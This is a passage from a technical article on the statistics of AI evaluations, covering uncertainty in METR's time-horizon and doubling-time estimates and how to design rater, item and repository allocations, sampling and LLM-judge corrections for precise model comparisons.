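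Horizon estimates also depend on how human times are calculated. Writing for METR in January 2026, Thomas Kwa said that using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise the human times by about 25 percent. METR also leaves out people's failed attempts, often because they failed for irrelevant reasons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28 to 47 percent. These choices change what a horizon means, so adding more tasks won't settle which to make.

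### Levels, neighbours and slopes

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so in a given repetition, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 have different sets of tasks. This doesn't affect the interval for a single horizon, but it discards the correlation between models that were evaluated on the same tasks.

In an invented example, three models come out at the same time and three more two years later. Each horizon has a 95 percent margin of one doubling, or a factor of two either way. The slope is the difference between the two groups' average log horizons, divided by two years. The table gives 95 percent margins in doublings.

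| Estimand | Separate draws | Correlation of 0.8 between all models | 0.8 within groups, 0.2 between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's horizon | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gap between two models in a group | 1.41 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Slope per year | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

For neighbouring models, separate draws make the margin more than twice as wide as it should be. For the slope, they can overstate or understate the uncertainty. If an easy set of tasks lengthens every horizon by the same factor, the trend line moves up without tilting, and separate draws overstate the uncertainty. But a four-minute horizon and a five-hour horizon depend mostly on different tasks. If the suite's few long tasks happen to be easy, they lengthen all the recent horizons together and make the trend steeper. With separate draws, this shared error averages out across the recent models, which understates the uncertainty.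 The last column is probably closer to METR's data, though the correlations are guesses.

When METR changed its evaluation software, o3's estimated horizon fell from 94 minutes (49 to 171) to 78 minutes (39 to 150). The intervals overlap almost completely. Yet when METR paired the scores by task, o3 and GPT-4o both did significantly better with the old software, while the other three models showed no significant difference. The paired test treated tasks as independent, so it may overstate the evidence somewhat, but it is a much better way to check whether the software affects performance than comparing the two intervals.

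Kwa says that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" than those for single horizons, but still sees little point in caring whether a new model's horizon is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. The table supports this view, since a margin of 0.63 doublings is a factor of about 1.5.

### The doubling time

The doubling time is the inverse of the slope when log time horizon is regressed on release date. METR's estimates of the doubling time, which are in days, depend on the task suite and the first year included in the fit.

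| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162 to 223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129 to 211) | 131 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The doubling time estimate of 196 days for version 1.1 uses the old horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR didn't test again. For models since 2023, the interval for the doubling time extends about 20 percent either side of the estimate, while the interval for Opus 4.5's horizon extends roughly a factor of two either way. The doubling time is more precise because horizons doubled 6.5 times between an early GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. An error of a factor of two in one of those horizons changes the number of doublings by only about 15 percent.

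The interval does not capture how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting year. The estimates for models since 2019 and since 2024 both fall outside the interval for models since 2023. Anyone who quotes a doubling time should therefore also give the period it covers.

The new suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, or 26 percent more doublings per year. Time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent. The set of models also changed. METR points out that its intervals describe the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, but the two suites share most of their tasks, so a change of this size is more surprising than it would be between independent suites. METR thinks the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of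 difficulty, in which case the two versions have slightly different estimands.

Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend than on the horizons. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole analysis, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The intervals for individual horizons widened by 14 percent. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3, but it would not change the slope of the trend if it shifted all horizons equally.

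An error that grows with task length would affect the slope. ErnestScribbler gives the example of METR assigning stronger people to harder tasks, which the available data can't test. Kwa argues that even this kind of error would hardly change the long-run doubling time, because task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. But Kwa also reports an objection from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, because most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, both released that year, the horizon grew by only 2.4 doublings. If overestimated task lengths had doubled Opus 4.5's horizon, the true growth would have been 1.4 doublings. An error of that size might remove the evidence for a recent acceleration, though the long-run trend would still hold.

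As METR describes it, the bootstrap doesn't resample models, so its interval leaves out how much individual models scatter around the trend. A forecast has to include that scatter. The precision also applies only to tasks that METR can score automatically, and doubling times were far less certain in the maintainer study.

### Growth curves that fit equally well

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, fitted all the models and tasks together. METR's curve uses only a task's length, but Moss gives each task its own difficulty:

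difficulty = a + b × ln(human time) + task effect

A random effect for each task allows two one-hour tasks to differ in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than usual for its length is as hard for a model as a typical task 4.7 times as long. Each task also has its own *discrimination*, which determines how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Each model's ability is the sum of a smooth curve over time and a random effect for that model.

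Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1), or 131 days (113 to 155), which is almost identical to METR's result. Moss's analysis accounts for models sharing the same tasks and for scatter among models, so omitting both seems to have had little effect on METR's interval for this period. The agreement doesn't rule out errors in the tasks or human times, because both analyses use the same ones. Moss warns that treating human times as known makes the interval too narrow.

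Moss then tried four curves for how ability grows over time. They predicted held-out results about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The table shows the average date on which the 50 percent horizon reaches each task length, with 95 percent intervals.

| Growth in log horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to Oct 2033) |
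| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either length. Each interval is valid only if its curve is correct, so none describes the full uncertainty about when AI will reach a one-month horizon.

Kwa replied in the comments that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which some of the curves probably wouldn't fit well, and guessed that exponential growth or a slightly faster power law would fit best. Moss then added an analysis of the combined data to the post, and the curves still fitted about equally well. But they all fitted poorly around a kink in the trend shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the older data mainly show that no single smooth curve is right.

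METR reports on its time horizons page that an exponential fits much better than a linear or hyperbolic curve for models up to March 2025. This is consistent with Moss, because METR's linear curve adds the same number of minutes each year, whereas Moss's straight line multiplies the horizon by the same factor each year. METR has ruled out some extreme alternatives, while Moss's curves bend only gently away from an exponential. Kwa had already noted in January that there is little data on how much faster than exponential future growth might be. In one forecasting model, changing that assumption alone can shift the predicted arrival of an automated coder between 2028 and 2050.

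### The dispute over 80 percent horizons

Moss also claimed that METR's 80 percent horizons are too long by about a factor of ten, because they describe a task of typical difficulty for its length instead of a random task of that length. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of passing a typical one-hour task, and that half of all one-hour tasks are three units of log-odds easier than that and half are three units harder. The model then passes 99 percent of the easier tasks and 31 percent of the harder ones, or 65 percent overall. The two definitions give the same horizon at a 50 percent success rate, because the easier and harder tasks balance.

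Moss is right that users care about random tasks. But METR fits its curve to the results of every task at each length, so in our example it would fit the 65 percent. Kwa replied with this argument, and Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR estimates success on typical tasks. The claim that the 80 percent horizons are far too long stayed in the title of the updated post.

For the newest AI model then in the analysis, Moss estimated an 80 percent horizon of about 110 minutes for typical tasks and 5 minutes for random ones, while METR estimated 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, which gave 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty, which would make random tasks look less predictable than they are.

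Barry's results for Opus 4.6 also count against Moss. A local regression follows the observed pass rates without assuming a logistic shape. By our calculation from the published figures, it fell to 80 percent at about 67 minutes. METR's curve reached 80 percent at 70 minutes. If METR's curve had missed the spread in difficulty, the local regression should have given a much shorter horizon. Most of the evidence suggests that METR's 80 percent horizons are, if anything, too short.

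### Equal steps that aren't equal

Nguyen and Fithian also give each task its own difficulty and add an effect for its family. They model average difficulty as a flexible function of how long tasks take humans, and they average over the spread in difficulty when they calculate horizons. On held-out task families, their estimates did better than a METR-style logistic model on all 12 measures they tried.

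They found that difficulty hardly changes as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Moss had thought a straight line adequate, but didn't test a flexible curve against it in this way.

When Nguyen and Fithian put their estimates of general ability on METR's scale, the estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. The slope of METR's plot is therefore a reasonable measure of how fast general ability on the suite has grown. The labels in minutes are less reliable, particularly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the relation between task length and difficulty may change again for tasks longer than any in the suite.

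### Horizons of current models

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizons page in May 2026, it posted a notice there that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. METR also warns on the page against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon.

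METR's newest evaluation is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on work that requires judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

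Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or roughly 40 hours. This is far above the old limit of 16 hours, so the figure depends heavily on the new long tasks and their human completion times.

Faisal also gives a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is shorter than the 131 days in version 1.1 but within that version's interval of 107 to 161 days. Both the task suite and the models have changed, and the previous suite change shortened the estimated doubling time by 34 days, so the lower figure is not enough to show that progress has sped up.

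## Designs that buy the most precision

The long tasks that METR added to its suite probably narrowed the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 more than the same number of typical tasks would have. Evaluators with estimates of the variance components can look for such gains in advance by comparing how much error each extra item, rater or repository would remove with how much it would cost.

### How many ratings per item

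Suppose we compare two models on n items and collect k ratings of each answer. If we ignore raters' favouritism for now, the error variance of each model's average is σ²(mi)/n + σ²(e)/nk. The cost is n × (cost per item + k × cost per rating). For a fixed budget, the error variance is therefore proportional to

(σ²(mi) + σ²(e)/k) × (cost per item + k × cost per rating)

When we multiply this out, one of the terms that depend on k grows in proportion to it and the other shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

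k = √[(cost per item / cost per rating) × (σ²(e) / σ²(mi))]

Extra ratings are worth buying when items are expensive, ratings are cheap and raters are noisy. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) puts a human judgment at $5 and an LLM judgment at $0.01 or less, so rating both models' answers to an item costs $10 with a human or $0.02 with an LLM. If each item costs another $10 to write, check and run, the invented components from earlier sections (0.050 for model-item and 0.080 for the residual) give a best k of √1.6 = 1.3 for human raters and √800 = 28 for LLM judges. The table shows what $2,000 buys.

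| Ratings per item | Items, experts | SE of the difference | Items, LLM judges | SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.051 | 200 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.052 | 199 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.059 | 198 | 0.027 |
| 9 | 20 | 0.077 | 196 | 0.024 |
| 28 | 7 | 0.124 | 189 | 0.024 |

One expert rating per item gives about the same precision as two. For LLM judges, nine ratings per item give as much precision as 28, but each has to come from a different judge with its own errors, because repeated calls to one judge mostly repeat the same errors. The smaller standard errors for LLM judges are not evidence that the judges are right.

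If the items already exist and cost only 10 cents to run, the best k falls to one for experts and about three for LLM judges.

### A new rater or new items

When every rater marks every item, raters' favouritism toward particular models adds σ²(mr)/nᵣ to the relative error variance. Starting from 100 items and 4 raters, adding either a fifth rater or 25 items requires 100 more ratings per model and lowers that variance from 0.00120 to 0.00106. The two reductions are equal because σ²(mi)/nᵢ and σ²(mr)/nᵣ both start at 0.0005. When those terms differ, the same number of extra ratings lowers the variance more if used to expand the facet (items or raters) with the larger term.

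If a new rater and new items would improve precision equally, the new rater is the better choice, because new items usually cost something to write and run. The exception is when recruiting and training a rater is expensive. With a single rater, adding a second lowers the error variance from 0.0033 to 0.0019, while doubling the items lowers it only to 0.0027. For one model's score, rater severity also matters, so we compare (σ²(r) + σ²(mr))/nᵣ with (σ²(i) + σ²(mi))/nᵢ. With 4 raters and 100 items, these are 0.0030 and 0.0011, so adding a rater is clearly better.

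*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports that students had to write at least four essays of each type to reach the target reliability with one human rater. Two essays of each type were enough with two raters. Both designs need four ratings per student for each type, but the second requires half as many essays.

### The limit to power

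The power of a study is its chance of detecting a real difference. Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, considered studies in which a sample of people responds to a sample of stimuli, such as photographs of faces. They showed that if the number of stimuli stays fixed, adding people raises power only to a maximum, which may be low. Many researchers wrongly assume that a large enough sample of people will bring power close to 100 percent.

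Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, plot an example with a medium-sized effect in which each stimulus appears in only one of the two conditions. We calculate from their formula that when stimuli account for 30 percent of the variance, power cannot exceed about 20 percent with eight stimuli or about 70 percent with 32, however many people take part.

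Having too few raters can impose the same limit on an AI evaluation. Suppose one model is truly better by 0.05 on our scale from 0 to 1. With 4 raters and unlimited items, the standard error of the difference is 0.032 and the t distribution has three degrees of freedom, so the study would detect the difference about 20 percent of the time. With 12 raters and unlimited items, it would detect the difference about 70 percent of the time.

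Judd and colleagues also point out that if two facets have similar variance components, but one has 300 levels and the other has 10, adding ten levels to the smaller facet will nearly always improve precision more than adding ten to the larger one.

### Why studies disagree about ratings per item

Two 2024 papers on human evaluation reach opposite conclusions about repeated ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* measured how often repeated studies rank systems in the same order, and found that rankings were consistently more stable with one rating on each of n documents than with two ratings on each of n/2. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* simulated comparisons of two models on seven data sets and found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, as many as 100 per item could give more reproducible results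 than fewer ratings on more items.

Both studies count only ratings toward the budget. If adding items doesn't use up the budget, one rating per item is always best under our formula, so the second result can't come from averaging ratings of the models' answers. It probably comes from metrics that compare a model's output with the human responses to each item. One person's response is a poor guide to what people in general think about a contentious item, and a poor reference affects both models' scores.

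The best number of ratings per item also depends on how a simulation treats raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), accounting for each rater's behaviour across items raised the budget needed for significant results. For one metric, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on DICES, a set of safety ratings, and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity data set. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result by Dorner and Hardt that favours more items, but only for large budgets and under particular assumptions about binary comparisons. Evaluators who want average scores should start from one or two ratings per item, while those who want to know how opinion divides on each item need many more.

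### Assigning raters to items and models

Suppose four raters can each mark 200 answers from two models. The table compares four ways to divide the work if each item costs $10 and each judgment costs $5.

| Plan | Items | Total cost | SE of the difference | SE of one model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed: all four raters mark both models on every item | 100 | $5,000 | 0.049 | 0.066 |
| Linked: two raters mark both models on each item | 200 | $6,000 | 0.044 | 0.061 |
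| Split: one rater marks both models on each item | 400 | $8,000 | 0.041 | 0.059 |
| Divided by model: each rater marks only one model | 200 | $6,000 | 0.114 | 0.082 |

Dividing raters by model is by far the worst plan, because the difference between models includes the difference in severity between their raters. In the other three plans, every rater marks answers from both models, so severity cancels and only favouritism towards one model remains. Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and they should see the answers in random order because marking one can affect how they judge the next.

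The crossed plan lets us compare any two raters on the same answers and estimate all seven variance components, but it uses four ratings per item when one or two would do. The split plan covers the most items. Judd and colleagues note that, for the same number of responses per person, giving each person different stimuli is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. But the split plan confounds raters with items, and it doesn't let us separate the model-item component from the residual.

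The linked plan is a compromise that divides 200 items into four blocks of 50. Raters 1 and 2 mark the first block, raters 2 and 3 the second, raters 3 and 4 the third, and raters 4 and 1 the last. Each rater shares items with two others, so a mixed model can separate rater severity from item difficulty even for raters who never mark the same item. If we cut both plans to $5,000, the standard error is 0.046 for the linked plan and 0.045 for the split plan. Because linking loses almost no precision, we think it is the best default for paid raters.

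Dividing the same amount of marking among more raters reduces the standard error the most. If 40 people each mark both models on 10 of the 400 items, the standard error falls from 0.041 to 0.027. The limit is how many qualified people an evaluator can find and train.

### Redesigning a study with four raters and three repositories

METR's maintainer study had two reviewers for one repository and one for each of the others. In an invented study with the same structure, two models each attempt 100 tasks spread equally over three repositories, and each patch gets one review. We use the earlier components, including 0.003 for the model-repository interaction.

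| Design | Reviews per model | SE of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 repositories, 4 maintainers | 100 | 0.076 |
| The same, with twice as many tasks | 200 | 0.066 |
| 12 repositories, 4 reviewers who each cover several | 100 | 0.064 |
| 12 repositories, each with its own maintainer | 100 | 0.059 |

Spreading 100 tasks over 12 repositories improves precision more than doubling the number of tasks in three repositories, and it also provides more degrees of freedom. When we treat each repository as one observation, going from three repositories to 12 lowers the multiplier for a 95 percent interval from 4.30 to 2.20, and the margin of error falls from about 33 points to 13.

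The last design still confounds each maintainer with a project. Having a second maintainer review a quarter of the tasks in each project would add 25 reviews per model and show how much maintainers of the same project disagree. Reviewers who cover several projects would better separate differences between reviewers from differences between projects, but an outsider may not know a project's conventions, and then the study would no longer measure whether the project's own maintainers would merge the patch.

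The allocation formula also gives the best number of tasks per repository:

√[(cost of a new repository / cost per task) × (variance within / variance between)]

In this example the variance is 0.130 within repositories and 0.005 between them, including the maintainer's favouritism. The optimal number of tasks per repository is about 11 if adding a repository costs as much as adding five tasks, and about 36 if it costs as much as adding 50. Taking 231 tasks from one project, as SWE-bench Verified does with Django, would be optimal only if adding a repository cost as much as adding about 2,000 tasks.

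### Stratified samples

Evaluators can also gain precision by *stratifying*, which means fixing how many items come from each category instead of leaving it to chance. Suppose half of a large task pool is easy, with a pass rate of 95 percent, and half is hard, with a pass rate of 50 percent. A simple random sample of 100 tasks has a standard error of 4.5 points, partly because it may contain too many or too few easy tasks. Taking exactly 50 of each lowers the standard error to 3.9 points.

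*Neyman allocation* samples each stratum in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. Here that means 30 easy tasks and 70 hard ones, which lowers the standard error to 3.6. The evaluator then has to weight the two pass rates equally, or the average will be too low. Stratifying helps less in a comparison, because much of the difference in difficulty cancels. Stratifying by repository doesn't help with generalizing to other repositories, because it treats the ones in the benchmark as the whole population.

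The same idea applies to judge calls. The method in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* repeats judge calls more often for the answers whose scores vary most, and *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) extends this to judges that differ in cost and reliability. Both methods reduce random noise in the scores but not the judges' bias.

### Repeating runs

Running a model several times on each question and averaging the results reduces the variance caused by randomness in its answers. Miller calculates the gain for a pass/fail test on which the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the average variance from randomness in a single run is 1/6. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the score by a third, four by half and six by five ninths. Unlimited runs would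 cut it by two thirds.

For two such models and 198 questions, Miller calculates that running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference detectable 80 percent of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points. With the correct paired variance (see the section on comparisons), the figures are 12.9 and 6.8. Using the same number of runs to ask 1,980 different questions once each would lower the difference to 4.1 points. Repeated runs are therefore mostly useful when no more questions are available or new ones are expensive to make.

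Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, setting it to zero makes the model always pass the questions it previously had a better than even chance of passing, and always fail the rest. This raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, which was the total variance of a single run at the original temperature, and repeated runs can no longer reduce it.

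An error bar based only on repeated runs treats the tasks as fixed. Terminal-Bench 2.0's leaderboard uses such error bars, and they do not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing recalculated the error bars to account for the choice of tasks and scaffolds, and they overlapped for all 16 pairs.

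### Dropping items that do not separate models

Items that every model passes or fails don't help rank the models, so dropping them reduces cost and may leave the ranking unchanged. However, the average score then describes only the remaining items. The screening can also become outdated. Anand's selected questions, for example, separated current frontier models much less well than they separated a wide mix of systems.

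Screening can also distort cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, used records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to estimate what it would cost to run each agent on a full benchmark. For SWE-bench Verified Mini, the typical estimate was 20.4 percent too low when they sampled only tasks with pass rates between 30 and 70 percent, compared with 1.5 percent too low when they sampled tasks at random. The screening had removed the hardest tasks, which cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for the middle group. Measuring costs on a separate random sample nearly eliminated the bias.

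Dropping weak agents early saves more money than dropping tasks. In *successive halving*, an evaluator runs every agent on a few tasks, eliminates the lower-scoring half and spends the next round's budget on the rest. Srinivasan and Menzies wanted to pick an affordable agent that did not score significantly below the best affordable one, and to succeed 80 percent of the time. Successive halving reached that target for $354, while running every agent on randomly chosen tasks cost $756. Running all 34 agent configurations on all 48 tasks cost $5,400.

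That target is lenient, because 48 tasks can't distinguish agents well. Even if every disagreement between two agents favours the same one, it takes six disagreements, a gap of 12.5 points, to reach significance. With realistic disagreements, the true gap must be about 21 points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The savings also assume that evaluators know each task's cost in advance. The surviving agent was partly lucky, so its score from the selection rounds is too high, and a fair estimate requires new tasks.

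### Correcting LLM judgments with human labels

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines many cheap LLM judgments with a small random sample of human ones. In its simplest form,

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the labelled answers

Suppose a model judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 0.70. On a random 50 of them, the judge's scores average 0.68 and human raters' scores average 0.60. The judge therefore scores about 0.08 too high, and the corrected average is 0.62. The error bar includes the uncertainty in the 0.08, which is estimated from only 50 answers. PPI++, a newer version of this method, gives the judge less weight when its scores predict the human scores poorly.

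In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Ian Arawjo extends PPI to nine common statistical tests and implements them in the evalstats package. The paper's main example uses 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English, presented as answers from an online course. The judge score for each essay was the average of six LLM judges' scores. For 30 randomly chosen essays per topic, the human label was the average of two trained raters' scores. Agreement was "substantial", with a weighted kappa of 0.66.

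| Analysis of the four topics | p-value |
|---|---|
| Judge scores alone | 0.00019 |
| Judge scores corrected by PPI | 0.31 |
| Human scores for all 860 essays | 0.47 |

Using the judges' scores alone would have led to a false finding, because the judges overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated those on another by 0.06. Errors that small barely reduce agreement on individual essays, but they shift the average for a whole topic. When Arawjo repeated the labelling 300 times with different random essays, the corrected test found a difference 5.0 percent of the time, which is the expected false positive rate for a test at the 5 percent level.

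High agreement between a judge and people does not protect against false positives. In Arawjo's simulations with short rating scales, false positives were most common when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90. A judge with a slight bias and little random noise agrees closely with people, but the low noise makes the bias look like a significant effect.

The saving in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between judge and human scores:

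effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human labels and N the number of judge scores. With 30 labels, 1,000 judge scores and a ρ² of 0.4, the result is 49. At the prices above, $10 of LLM judgments replaces about $95 of human ones. Even unlimited judge scores would raise the result only to 50, so raising it much further would require a better judge or more human labels.

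Arawjo advises at least 30 labels per condition and a ρ² of at least 0.4, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using. The labelled items must be a random sample, and evaluators must not use them to tune the judge. In a paired comparison, people should label the same items for every model.

PPI treats the human labels as the standard. If the two people who supply them share a preference for one model's style, the corrected result will reflect that preference, and the interval won't account for it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) makes a similar point about clinical evaluations, where the reliability of the human ratings is uncertain. Arawjo leaves extensions to multiple raters and mixed models for future work. For now, evaluators who want to generalize to other raters should divide the labeling among many people.

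### Running a pilot

The calculations in this section need variance components, which usually come from a small pilot. In a good pilot, several raters score several models' answers to the same items, under the prompts and scaffolds the main study might use. If items come in groups, Miller recommends drawing whole groups, because isolated items can't be used to estimate how scores within a group are related.

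Evaluators must decide which facets are random before running the D-study. If they treat the pilot's raters as fixed, the D-study won't count the raters' favouritism as error, so it will show no benefit from adding raters to average that favouritism out.

Messing's AILuminate study used a D-study to compare the projected precision and cost of 360 designs. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5 percent, at 120 times the cost. Without a larger budget, the best design would cut the standard error by just 9 percent.

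A single faulty condition can distort a pilot's variance estimates. In Messing's test on multiple-choice questions, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off. Messing excluded that prompt, and prompts accounted for 2.7 percent of the variance of the average score. The share would have been 70 percent if Messing had kept the prompt and marked the cut-off responses wrong.

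Even a sound pilot estimates some components badly. Suppose four raters each score five models on the same 20 items, giving 400 scores, and the true components are those of our example. The table shows our calculation of where 95 percent of pilot estimates would fall.

| Component | True value | Range of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Model-item | 0.050 | 0.030 to 0.074 |
| Residual | 0.080 | 0.066 to 0.095 |
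| Model-rater | 0.002 | −0.002 to 0.008 |

These errors have fairly little effect on the best number of ratings per item, k, because the formula takes a square root. At expert prices, the best k varies only from 1.0 to 1.6 across the range for the model-item component. The errors have a larger effect on the number of raters. Suppose we want favouritism to add no more than 0.03 to the standard error of a difference. We would need five raters based on the true component, but about 17 based on an estimate at the top of the range. About a fifth of such pilots would give a negative estimate, which might persuade an evaluator that one rater is enough.

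Using eight raters and 10 items for the same 400 scores would not improve the estimate of favouritism, because each rater's leaning towards a model would be estimated from half as many items. Evaluators can do better by combining the pilot with variance components from similar published studies and choosing a design that is still precise enough if favouritism is several times the estimate. They can also recruit more raters than the pilot results would justify and give each one less to mark, which costs little if training is quick.
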